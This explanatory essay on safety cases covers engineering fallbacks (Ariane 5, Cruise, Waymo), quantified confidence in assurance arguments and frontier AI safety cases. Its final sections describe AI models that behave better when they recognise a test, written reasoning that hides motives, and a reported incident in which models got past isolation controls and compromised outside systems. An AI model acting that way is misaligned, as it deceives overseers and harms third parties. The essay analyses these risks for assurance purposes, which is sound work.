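The calculation assumes that fallback is much safer than an undetected failure. This was not true of the backup on the first Ariane 5 rocket, and the rocket broke up as a result on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The official inquiry board reported the cause that July.

Ariane 5 had two inertial reference units, which track the rocket's position and movement. They had identical hardware and software, and one was active while the other was on standby. Much of the software came from the earlier Ariane 4. One routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit format, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. The engineers had left this conversion unprotected. The number had stayed within range on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster.

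The standby unit failed and shut down first. The active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later, leaving no working unit to switch to. The main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to one side. The routine that caused the failure had no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off.

The board found that the designers had concentrated on random hardware faults. An identical spare protects well against these because they rarely affect both units on the same flight. But the two units received the same inputs and relied on the same false assumption, so the second added no protection. In the formula, $f$ therefore equals $u$. Total risk rises from 119 to about 1,010 in a million, and better detection no longer reduces it.

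### A fallback chosen on a wrong reading: Cruise

The fallback in the Cruise collision worked as its designers intended, but it was wrong for the situation. On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about six metres and reaching about 12 km/h.

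In the recall notice it filed that November, Cruise said that its software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. Pulling over is a sensible response to a minor side impact because it clears the road and brings the vehicle to a safer place, but it is safe only if nobody is under the vehicle. The software did not adequately check this assumption, which a collision gives reason to doubt.

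Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A rate that low would hardly affect the vehicle's overall safety record, so engineers would have had to examine the fallback separately to find the fault. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed their software so that they would stay still after such a crash.

A better specification would let the vehicle move after hitting something only if it had positive evidence that nobody was underneath. Otherwise it would stay still and call for help. A stationary car can cause another crash, but on a city street this is usually a smaller risk than moving with a person trapped below. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) illustrate the general point with aircraft fire suppression. Engineers who add such a system must also analyse the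 hazards of its failures.

### Withdrawing part of a service: Waymo

A company can also apply a fallback to a whole fleet by stopping the part of the service that its evidence no longer supports. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, did this repeatedly in 2026. It describes the first restrictions in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a recall notice filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

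On 11 April a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a freeway construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo's Field Safety Committee started reviewing the events on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had introduced operational measures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The committee met the next day and imposed restrictions again. Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

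The notice attributes the Bay Area events to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. So some of the cars may have entered a construction zone while avoiding another hazard. The remedy included better recognition of construction zones and lower speeds when a car detected that it might be in one.

The problem returned in the autumn, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted driverless freeway operation, calling the repeated incidents an imminent hazard to public safety. Despite the headline, the order applied only to California, and Waymo itself extended the pause to its other markets.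 City-street rides continued, and EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that freeway testing with trained specialists did too.

This kind of fallback is practical because a route planner can exclude freeways reliably, and passengers can usually still reach their destination by a slower route. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the company had offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 areas, so the other eight lost no service.

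Continuing to drive on city streets needs its own justification, even though the problem was discovered on freeways. City streets have construction zones too, and a car that fails to recognise cones on a freeway might also fail to recognise them in town. Lower speeds reduce the likely harm, but the safety case still has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

The events also show why it matters who has the right to restore normal operation. In the spring, Waymo's committee set the restrictions and the conditions for ending them. In November, the DMV made lifting its restriction conditional on Waymo showing that its corrective action was effective. After one fix has failed, it is reasonable for someone outside the company to decide when normal operation can resume.

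### Handing over to a person

Many fallbacks end with a person taking control. ASTM allows a human to act as the recovery function, and Nagarajan and colleagues describe a machine-learning autopilot with a verified controller as its first backup and the pilot as its second. But ASTM also requires a recovery function to be available when the monitor selects it, which is difficult to guarantee if the person has had nothing to do for an hour.

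The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping normally gives a driver at least ten seconds to respond to a request to take over before the car begins to stop by itself. At 60 km/h, a car travels 167 metres in that time. The car therefore needs a guarantee that still holds for those ten seconds.

Remote operators also face the problem that a false assumption can affect a whole fleet at once. Suppose one operator looks after 20 delivery vehicles and needs two minutes to help each. On an ordinary day, calls rarely overlap. When the thunderstorm arrives, all 20 vehicles may call at once, and the last would wait 38 minutes. A company that estimated waiting times from ordinary days would badly underestimate $f$.

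### When handing over leaves performance no worse

A company may want to promise that a system with a fallback performs at least as well as the people or tools it replaced. In *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, a framework for using AI in safety-critical engineering, Tan (2026) works out when this is true. An AI system produces an output, and a gate either accepts it or sends the case to a fallback. Tan compares this arrangement with the incumbent process, which is whatever would have done the whole job without AI.

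The main condition is fallback-performance equivalence. On the cases that the gate rejects, the fallback must succeed as often as the incumbent would have. The rejected cases then make no difference to the comparison, which leaves only the accepted ones. If the gate accepts a fraction $P(E)$ of cases, the change in the overall success rate is at least

$$P(E)\,(m - \eta - \gamma).$$

Here $m$ is the incumbent's error rate on the accepted cases, $\eta$ is the share of accepted outputs that violate the written specification, and $\gamma$ is the share that satisfy the specification but fail to do what people need. The new arrangement is certain to be no worse if $m$ is at least $\eta + \gamma$.

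It is easy to use the wrong figure for $m$. Suppose the delivery company uses AI to label recorded scenes and sends the scenes the gate rejects to human labellers. Without the AI, people would mislabel 3% of all scenes. The gate accepts the easiest 80%, of which people would mislabel 1% and the AI mislabels 1.5%. The AI's error rate is half the human average, but using it raises the overall error rate from 3% to 3.4%.

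The equivalence assumption can also fail. The people in this example would get 11% of the rejected scenes wrong without AI. If seeing the AI's rejected guess raises this to 15%, the combined error rate becomes 4.2%. Tan suggests withholding the rejected guess or having people judge the scene before they see it, but doesn't treat either as proof that the problem is gone.

The condition is even harder to meet when the fallback takes over partway through a task. A remote operator who takes over a vehicle halfway across a junction is in a worse position than a driver who has been watching the road all along, so evidence about ordinary human driving does not establish equivalence.

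Tan's result also assumes a recurring population of cases with known probabilities. If the streets change, all the error rates may change too. In Tan's demonstration, an AI-written design program for part of an aircraft wing passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt, which provides no evidence of how well the fallback for a rejected design would have worked. Tan therefore requires separate evidence of a fallback's quality and availability wherever they matter.

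### When there is nowhere safe to stop

Some systems, such as a rocket in flight, cannot safely stop the way a car can park. Ariane 5's guidance units shut down when they detected an error, which left the rocket without guidance. The inquiry board suggested that the units could have kept supplying their best estimates. The fallback in such systems has to keep working, perhaps with lower performance, until the system can stop safely.

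This limits what the system may do while everything still seems normal. Twin-engine airliners, for example, may fly only on routes where they can reach a suitable airport on one engine within an approved time. Before take-off, the airline has to plan for an engine failure, because an aircraft already over the ocean may be too far from a suitable airport.

The same reasoning sets the latest time at which a drone can turn back. Suppose its battery lasts 30 minutes, it flies out at 15 metres per second, and its recovery controller brings it back at 10 metres per second. Each minute of outward flight needs a minute and a half of return flight, so the recovery function must take over within 12 minutes. If a headwind cuts the return speed to 5 metres per second, the limit falls to 7.5 minutes. A drone that turns back after 12 minutes will run out of power before it gets back, even if its monitor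 and switch work correctly.

If no fallback can bring the aircraft home, the least harmful option may be to crash it deliberately. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German Aerospace Center project on cargo drones that fly over unpopulated land. If a drone leaves its permitted area, the system ends the flight to keep the drone away from populated areas. The safety claim concerns the people below, so losing the aircraft does not violate it. The claim does depend on the map of populated areas being right and on the drone coming down before it reaches them.

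Conversation can lack a safe stopping state too. In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) tested a system in which a second model checks the first one's replies and can block, regenerate or redirect them. Its uses included autism therapy at home and calming situations in schools. They warn that a badly judged reply may seem dismissive to a distressed person and make the distress worse. Silence could have the same effect, so blocking a reply is not always safe. They do not claim an absolute guarantee, because the system has to estimate the person's state and social norms are hard to turn into rules. A fallback for such a system would need a person who can join the conversation, and the service should not start a conversation when nobody is available to join.

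## Allowing for the chance that the argument is wrong

The risk calculation for fallbacks included a chance that the main assumption is false, but it covers only that named assumption. A safety case can also fail because of an arithmetic error, a mistaken theory or a condition that nobody wrote down. Whoever approves the system has to decide how much to allow for these other possibilities.

### The case for an unconditional promise

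A conditional promise limits the risk as long as certain assumptions hold. An unconditional promise limits the total risk, including the risk that arises when those assumptions are false. The argument for requiring an unconditional promise has three premises:

1. The public bears the harm whether or not the assumptions hold.
2. A conditional promise puts no limit on the harm when they fail.
3. Whoever approves the system has to weigh all the harm it might do.

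The decision therefore needs an estimate that covers both situations.

A company might dispute the third premise by arguing that other people are responsible for keeping some assumptions true. A brake manufacturer can promise that its brakes work if the owner maintains them, because owners have accepted that job. But nobody has agreed to keep the town's streets the way they were when the crew recorded them.

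The more common objection accepts all three premises but denies that anyone can supply the estimate. Engineers can calculate how often the failures included in their model will occur, but they have no data on the failures it leaves out. A guess would look as reliable as the measured figures beside it, and other people would soon use it in their calculations. On this view, the responsible course is to state the assumptions and give no estimate.

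An approver who approves the vehicle is judging the missing figure to be small enough, even if they refuse to write it down. Leaving it out may still avoid giving a false impression of precision.

### From one in a billion to one in a million

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report in which experts put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is the probability of the catastrophe if the experts' argument is sound. Let $X$ be the catastrophe, $A$ the statement that the argument is sound, and $q$ the chance that it is not. Then

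$$P(X) = (1-q)\,P(X \mid A) + q\,P(X \mid \neg A).$$

Suppose the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed and, if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening. The last term is then one in a million, so the total is about a thousand times the experts' figure. Further work on the original calculation would hardly lower the total, which would still be about one in a million even if the experts had arrived at one in a trillion.

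The correction matters only for very small risks. With the same one in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the delivery vehicle's 10% miss rate would rise only to 10.09%, even if a flaw meant that the detector missed everything. The claim that at most one obstacle scene in a million ends in serious injury is affected much more. If a flaw meant that one scene in 1,000 ended in serious injury, the same chance of a flaw would double the risk.

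To judge whether one in 1,000 is a reasonable figure for the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues look at how often journals retract papers. In a large database of biomedical research, the raw rate was about six in 100,000. According to a statistical model, the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat retractions as a lower limit on serious errors, since many flawed papers are never retracted.

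Retractions of biomedical papers are good evidence that experts often make mistakes, but a weak basis for estimating the chance that the argument in a particular safety case is wrong. Some retractions are for misconduct, and biomedical papers differ from engineering arguments in length, method and amount of review.

### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues split the soundness of an argument into three parts. The theories behind it must be adequate ($T$), the model built from them must be adequate ($M$), and the calculations must be correct ($C$). If calculation errors are independent of the other two,

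$$P(A) = P(T)\,P(M \mid T)\,P(C).$$

"Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose. Newton's mechanics is adequate for a braking distance, though not for an electron's orbit.

Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because his theory was incomplete. He worked from the planet's loss of heat, and nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces more. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the relevant physics, but their model left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because of a calculation error. One piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

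A change in the streets makes the delivery vehicle's model inadequate. An assumption monitor might detect that change, but a separate check would be needed to discover that a programmer had sorted the calibration scores in the wrong order. Such mistakes are common even when lives depend on the result. Ord and colleagues cite studies of hospital drug charts that imply dosing errors in about 1% to 2% of cases, and they consider 1 in 1,000 a reasonable estimate of the chance that a risk analyst gets a simple calculation wrong.

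Small chances of error add up in a long argument. Before a particle collider near New York started up in 2000, physicists estimated that the risk of it creating a form of matter capable of destroying the Earth was at most two in a billion per year. Their argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing an error, which is more than a million times that limit.

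The argument was flawed because it relied partly on the fact that the Earth and other bodies have survived natural collisions of the same kind, and nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had not. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out when the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected analysis put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The original argument was unsound but its reassuring conclusion still held, illustrating that $P(X \mid \neg A)$ can be very small.

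### The figure that nobody knows

Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea what value to give $P(X \mid \neg A)$. The formula makes this uncertainty explicit but does not reduce it. In their example, changing the value from one in 1,000 to one in ten raises the total risk to one in 10,000, and changing it to one in a million lowers the total to two in a billion.

One objection is that extra uncertainty could lower the risk as easily as raise it. This is true for a risk of 50%, but when the estimate is one in a billion, almost any alternative is higher. Another objection is that the same reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, because nobody can prove that this is harmless. The paper answers that no plausible mechanism connects a pencil with disaster, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause one. The paper also applies the argument to itself. Even if there is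 a 90% chance that the paper is wrong and the experts' figure should stand, the estimate rises from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

The reply about the pencil depends on judging which mechanisms are plausible, which the formula cannot do. Johnson (2017), a legal scholar, takes this further in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*. Johnson accepts that the chance of error can far exceed a small computed probability, but concludes that courts should then assess the risk qualitatively, by asking who made the safety argument, what those people stood to gain, and how many judgement calls the argument required.

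Johnson's main example is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator that the physics laboratory CERN runs near Geneva. In 1999 physicists gave an assurance that no collider in the foreseeable future could create a black hole. Two teams showed in 2001 that the Large Hadron Collider might. CERN then argued that any black hole would evaporate at once, but a pioneer of the theory of black hole evaporation questioned it in 2004. A new argument followed in 2008, based partly on observations of stars. All five members of the group that reviewed the collider's safety worked in CERN's theory division. This history gives a court reasons to examine the safety arguments more closely, though, as Johnson acknowledges, it doesn't show that the collider was dangerous.

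Qualitative statements have their own weakness, as Johnson's example also shows. They can become stronger as people repeat them. The 2008 paper found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". The review group, relying on that paper, wrote of "no conceivable danger", and a CERN committee then called the group's report "proof" of safety. Neither change was based on new evidence. A numerical limit would have been harder to strengthen unnoticed.

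Instead of guessing the unknown figure in the formula, we can work out how large it could be before the risk became unacceptable. Ord and colleagues do this for the Large Hadron Collider. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of destroying the Earth given a flaw would have to be below about 0.15%. Anyone who wanted to go ahead would have to defend the claim that it is that low.

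The exercise is more practical for the delivery vehicle. Suppose the safety case supports a limit of one serious injury per million obstacle scenes, the regulator will tolerate two, and the assessor sees a 1% chance that the argument is wrong. The injury rate if the argument is wrong must then be no more than about one per 10,000 scenes. The company can compare that with the rate expected from a vehicle that detects nothing. If the expected rate at 20 km/h is higher than one per 10,000, the vehicle needs a lower speed or a separate means of braking. This largely answers the objection that nobody can quantify what lies outside their model, because a limit based on speed and weight does not depend on why the detector failed. The same approach does not work for a system whose worst behaviour has no physical limit.

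### A conservative bound

British nuclear regulators faced a version of this problem in the early 1990s. The Sizewell B reactor had a software-based emergency shutdown system that was originally required to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, partly because a simpler hardware system could also shut the reactor down. The regulators accepted the weaker figure, and later tests supported it.

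In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) recall that some people at the time seemed to reason that if they were fairly confident of a failure probability of one in 10,000, they could claim one in 1,000 and treat it as certain. Bishop and colleagues worked out how much confidence that step requires.

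Suppose an engineer has a doubt of $x$ about the claim that the failure probability is at most $y$. The most pessimistic belief consistent with this is that the failure probability is exactly $y$ with probability $1-x$, and that otherwise the system fails every time. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most

$$(1-x)\,y + x = x + y - xy.$$

This is Ord and colleagues' formula for the case where a wrong argument makes disaster certain. To claim 0.001 using $y = 0.0001$, the engineer's doubt can be at most about 0.0009, so the engineer must be 99.91% confident in the stronger claim, and being "fairly confident" is far from enough. Because the formula is symmetric in $x$ and $y$, the doubt can never exceed the failure probability that the engineer wants to claim. For a limit of one in a billion, the doubt would have to be below one in a billion.

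Bishop and colleagues consider the bound too conservative to be useful without further evidence, but successful tests lower it quickly. With 99% confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.0005, the bound starts at about 0.0105 and falls to 0.00057 after 50 demands without a failure. Even one successful test rules out a system that always fails. After 50, the worst remaining possibility is a failure rate of about 2%, because a much higher rate would probably have shown up in the tests and a much lower one would cause fewer failures.

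The bound stays above 0.0005 however many tests the system passes, unless the engineer also gives some probability to the system having no faults. If that probability is 50% from the start, 100 successes bring the bound down to 0.00028.

The tests must represent actual use, and whoever judges them must recognise every failure. If the whole 1% of doubt is about whether the streets still resemble the recordings, passing more recorded scenes does not reduce it, and the bound stays at 0.0105.

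### Confidence in a whole safety case

Bishop and colleagues start from one engineer's confidence in one claim, but assessing a complete safety case requires judging many claims together. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) propose a method that applies logic first and probability last.

The first step is to build a positive argument in which, as far as possible, the subclaims guarantee the claim above them. If the company argues that the vehicle is safe because it has dealt with collisions and battery fires, it must add a "side claim" that there are no other serious hazards, and support it with separate evidence. Stating the side claim gives reviewers something specific to challenge.

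The evidence must also distinguish the claim from its opposite. A week without an accident is likely whether the detector misses 10% of obstacles or 20%, so it barely supports the claim that the detector misses 10%. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend comparing how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false, usually in words such as "high" and "low".

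Reviewers then search for defeaters. A doubt may remain as residual only if its risk is below an agreed threshold, and the number of such doubts matters too. Ten minor unresolved warnings from a code-checking program might be acceptable when a hundred would not.

The aim is an "indefeasible" case, meaning that no credible new information would change the decision. Nobody can prove that a search has found every credible doubt, so calling a case indefeasible is a judgement about how thorough the search was. Ord and colleagues' formula still applies to an indefeasible case, though the chance of a flaw should be smaller.

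Bloomfield and Rushby assign probabilities only after the argument has passed these checks. In the 2020 version, if a claim's subclaims were independent, confidence in the claim was the product of the confidence in each subclaim. Otherwise, engineers could add up their doubts about the subclaims, which is safe but often very pessimistic.

### A trial on a frontier AI model

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applied this method to part of a hypothetical safety case for a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models). The case's conclusion was that the model could not seriously help people carry out cyberattacks. One claim was that the developer would take the model offline within seven days of a new kind of attack appearing, allowing up to one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to remove the model.

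The argument needed a side claim that these steps would follow one another without delay. The researchers also noted a defeater, that staff might not follow the emergency procedure under pressure. They put confidence in the three steps at 48%, 81% and 56%. Multiplying these gives about 22%, while adding up the doubts gives 115%, which leaves no confidence.

The researchers then asked how much confidence each component would need for a seven-component fragment to reach 95%. Under either rule, it was about 99.3%. A full safety case is much larger, and with 100 independent components, each would need about 99.95%, which seems unachievable for claims about what attackers or staff will do.

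To make the individual estimates less subjective, the researchers tried using a panel of language models instead of human experts. The panel followed the Delphi method, in which members estimate separately and then revise in rounds. Other people can repeat the procedure and inspect the reasoning. But language models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that an estimate is right.

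Practitioners are mostly sceptical of such figures. In a 2024 interview study cited in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, 13 of 19 practitioners had a negative view of quantitative methods, five had no clear opinion and one was positive. Some doubted that anyone could reduce qualitative evidence to a single trustworthy number. The one supporter had used Bayesian networks, which model how uncertain quantities depend on one another, and had found that experts could give useful estimates for them. These 19 interviews can't show whether the methods work, but they suggest that few people in the field rely on them. AI developers also tend to report risk in levels such as "low" rather than as numbers.

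### The critique of quantified confidence

The most detailed criticism is Graydon and Holloway's NASA report, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). They examined 12 methods and found little evidence that any would give trustworthy results in practice. The methods' inventors had usually supported them with an example that produced a plausible answer, rather than an experiment or a historical study. When Graydon and Holloway varied those examples, the methods gave implausible answers.

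In one variation, a claim rests on 20 subclaims. Confidence is high in 19 of them and very low in the last, but the method still gives high confidence in the whole claim. Another variation starts with two subclaims at 95% and 50%, which average 72.5%. Dividing the stronger one into ten parts, each still at 95%, raises the average to 90.9% without any new evidence. In a method based on Bayesian networks, cutting confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.01% lowered confidence that the system was safe only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

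In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) reply that their method would reject most of these arguments before calculating anything, because a subclaim with very low confidence would fail the check for soundness. They also multiply by confidence in the side claim, so the result would be close to zero if the list of hazards were almost certainly incomplete. They call the example with ten parts contrived, because each part of a divided test campaign would deserve less confidence than the whole.

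The reply is effective against the extreme examples, but less so when every subclaim is good enough to pass and some are weaker than others, because the result then depends heavily on the rule for combining them. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend multiplying confidence or adding doubts for every case, and instead choose a rule based on how the subclaims relate. Their example has three subclaims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%.

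| How the subclaims support the main claim | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|
| All three are needed, and their dependence is unknown | At least 55% |
| All three are needed, and they are independent | 61.2% |
| Each covers a separate, equally important part | 85% |
| Each supports the whole claim, but they overlap completely | 90% |
| Each supports the whole claim independently | 99.7% |

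The doubt ranges from 45% to 0.3% with the same three starting figures. Choosing the row takes judgement and is easy to get wrong. In another of their examples, a system faces one hazard alone, another alone, or some other combination. These situations carry 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk, and confidence in handling them is 90%, 95% and 80%. The weighted average, 90.5%, is the right figure if exactly one of the situations will arise and the claim is that the system will handle it. But if the claim is that the system can handle all three, confidence in it cannot be higher than 80%, the lowest of the three figures.

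For the seven-day claim in the cyberattack case, Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that multiplication was right after all because each step depends on the success of the one before, so confidence remains at 22%.

They defend numbers partly by pointing out that words can be misunderstood. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, American officials understood "fair chance" differently, which contributed to its failure. But they also cite the space shuttle Challenger disaster, in which managers relied on risk figures that understated what the engineers did not know.

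Numbers are most convincing here for comparing arguments or finding the doubt that matters most. Bloomfield and Rushby cautioned that the absolute values from their earlier method meant little. But an approver who has to compare the risk with a fixed limit needs an absolute value, and no experiment has yet shown that these methods provide a reliable one.

### Adding a second argument

If no single argument is certain enough, a company can offer two. Suppose testing leaves 5% doubt about a claim and a mathematical analysis of the software leaves 10% doubt. If the doubts are independent, the chance that both arguments fail is 0.5%, so confidence in the claim rises to 99.5%.

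The claim that the arguments are independent also needs support. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example with 90% confidence in independence and multiply the combined confidence by that figure, which reduces it to about 89.5%. That can't be the confidence the evidence supports, because testing alone gave 95% and a second argument in favour should not lower it. Multiplying assumes that if the arguments are not independent, the claim they support is false. But confidence is still 95% even if they overlap completely, so averaging the two cases, weighted by their probabilities, gives about 99%.

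Arguments about the same system usually share something. The delivery company might support its 10% miss rate with calibration on the recorded scenes and with a simulator whose streets its engineers modelled on the same recordings. Both arguments fail if the real streets are different. If $s$ is the chance that a shared assumption is false, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the chances that each argument fails independently for other reasons, the chance that both fail is

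$$s + (1-s)\,d_1 d_2.$$

Suppose each argument has a 5% chance of failing, and the shared assumption accounts for four of those five percentage points. The chance that both fail is then about 4.0%, compared with 0.25% if they were independent. The simulator still helps, since it may reveal a programming error in the calibration. But adding more arguments based on the same recordings, however many, could not bring the chance that they all fail below 4%.

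It is better to choose a second argument that works when the first one fails. Ord and colleagues commend the 2008 safety paper on the Large Hadron Collider for doing this. The paper first argues that any black hole would quickly decay. If it did not, it would probably keep its electric charge, and the survival of the Earth and other bodies under natural collisions would then be reassuring. If black holes were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have destroyed stars that astronomers can still observe.

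Even so, the same two physicists wrote all three steps, so a blind spot they share could affect all of them. Ord and colleagues recommend that other researchers repeat the calculations independently, and that one team assess the risk while another tries to demonstrate a danger. For the delivery vehicle, a second team could base its argument on collisions at walking pace, without using the recordings. Its conclusion would not depend on what the streets look like, though it would depend on the speed limiter working.

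## Safety cases for frontier AI models

A frontier AI model, unlike a slow delivery vehicle, has no physical limit on the harm it can do. Thousands of copies of the same model may write software, answer medical questions and operate a company's computers at the same time. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why they think such systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. According to Feakins and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute started a research programme on safety cases that year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety frameworks.

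A safety case for a frontier AI model usually argues that the model cannot cause serious harm, that safeguards would stop it if it tried, or that it would not try. All three arguments rely heavily on tests, so they need an assumption linking the tests to actual use. This assumption is hard to state and even harder to check.

### From tests to use

Unlike the delivery company, which can list its streets and hours, the developer of a general-purpose model can't list every condition of use, because users decide what the model is for. *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* gives the example of a charity whose AI agent reads donor records and sends emails. Suppose the agent leaks nothing confidential in 10,000 tests. If the tests are a random sample of its future work, they support a leak rate below 0.03% at 95% confidence. But next month the staff may start using the agent to negotiate with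 suppliers, which none of the tests covered. The essay also warns that people often go from "we saw no leak" to "it cannot leak" without noticing.

A statistical bound applies only to the system that the engineers tested, and a new version of a model is a different system. Repeating the old tests on the new version may not help. An argument that a model is unable to do something needs tests that the model fails, and developers run out of these as models improve. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated AI research at "low", but with less conviction, because its best task-based tests had saturated. The models did so well on them that the tests no longer measured the limits of their ability.

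### Models that recognise a test

Testing assumes that a system behaves in a test as it would in use. Volkswagen's diesel cars violated this assumption until 2015. Their software detected laboratory emissions tests and fully ran the pollution controls only during them. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers programmed this deliberately, but a language model could learn similar behaviour without anyone intending it if training rewards good behaviour mainly in situations that look like tests.

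A model that behaves better when it recognises a test undermines the step from test results to deployment, just as a failure of exchangeability would. Suppose a model recognises 99% of its tests and never mistakes real work for a test. It behaves perfectly when it recognises a test, and otherwise does something harmful in 1% of tasks. Among 10,000 tests there are about 100 that it doesn't recognise, and it misbehaves in about one of them. The developer sees a failure rate of 0.01%, but the rate in use is 1%, a hundred times as high. The total variation distance between tests and use is at least 0.99, so a bound based on that distance guarantees almost nothing.

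Running more tests of the same kind would not reveal the problem. If the developer knew which tests the model had not recognised as tests, it could base its bound on those alone. The table shows what would remain if the model passed all 10,000 tests.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Tests that still count | Upper limit on the failure rate in use, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | 0.03% |
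| 90% | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 99% | 100 | 3% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 26% |
| 100% | 0 | no limit |

Even these limits assume that the unrecognised tests resemble real work in every other way that matters. The developer also has to find out which tests the model did not recognise. A model's written reasoning may mention that a task looks like a test, but the model could recognise one without mentioning it. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research, some of it from Anthropic, showing that written reasoning does not always reflect a model's motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions. A safety case that relies on this training having worked needs to list that as an assumption.

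A developer could instead check a random sample of the model's real work, as the delivery company does with its footage. This sample comes from the right source, but the model must already be in use, and checking its work afterwards is too late to prevent a catastrophe.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) combines checks during use with a limit on what the model may do. It proposes training AI systems by having them argue against each other, with the aim of making honesty the winning strategy. The sketch makes four claims: the system has become good at debate, good debaters are mostly honest, the system will not become much less honest during deployment, and the setting tolerates some errors. To support the third claim, the developer keeps training the system during deployment. Because the argument relies on some errors being tolerable, it does not extend to tasks in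 which one mistake could be catastrophic.

### Anthropic's August 2026 report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report, a 186-page assessment of catastrophic risks, on 14 August 2026. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the report covers three threat models, or routes to catastrophe: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. A misaligned model is one that acts against its developer's intentions. Anthropic set out its argument about misalignment formally, and its arguments about the other two threat models less formally.

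The three routes are not exhaustive, so a company can be right about each and still be wrong about the total risk. Without a well-supported side claim that no other route is serious, a rating of "low" applies only to the routes somebody has examined.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk to "low", from "very low" in February. A reader cannot tell from these labels alone how much the risk has grown, or what observation would show that "low" is wrong.

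The Next Web considers another disclosure more serious. Anthropic uses programs called classifiers to block answers that could help someone build a biological weapon. It first deployed models with this protection in May 2025, but until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on some of its traffic, including 133 million contractor chats.

Tests of a classifier show what it does with the conversations it receives, but not whether it receives every conversation. The assumption that it does was false from the start for the contractor traffic, just as the 10% guarantee would be if the crew had recorded the wrong streets. This assumption was also much easier to check than most assumptions about AI, because Anthropic could have compared the number of conversations with the number of classifier verdicts.

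Anthropic issued the earlier ratings in February, while the classifiers were still off for this traffic, and writing them did not reveal the gap. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company retroactively raised its assessment of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons after it disclosed the gap. Correcting a rating is a proper response to a failed assumption, but it could not protect anyone during the preceding eleven months. An entry written in advance could have required staff to cut off any traffic that bypassed the classifiers.

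Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that its safeguards prevent the misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. The gap concerned a different safeguard, but it is still a reason to ask how Anthropic knows that each of its safeguards is running.

### OpenAI's containment failures

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards reduced. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes in general terms how the models got past controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

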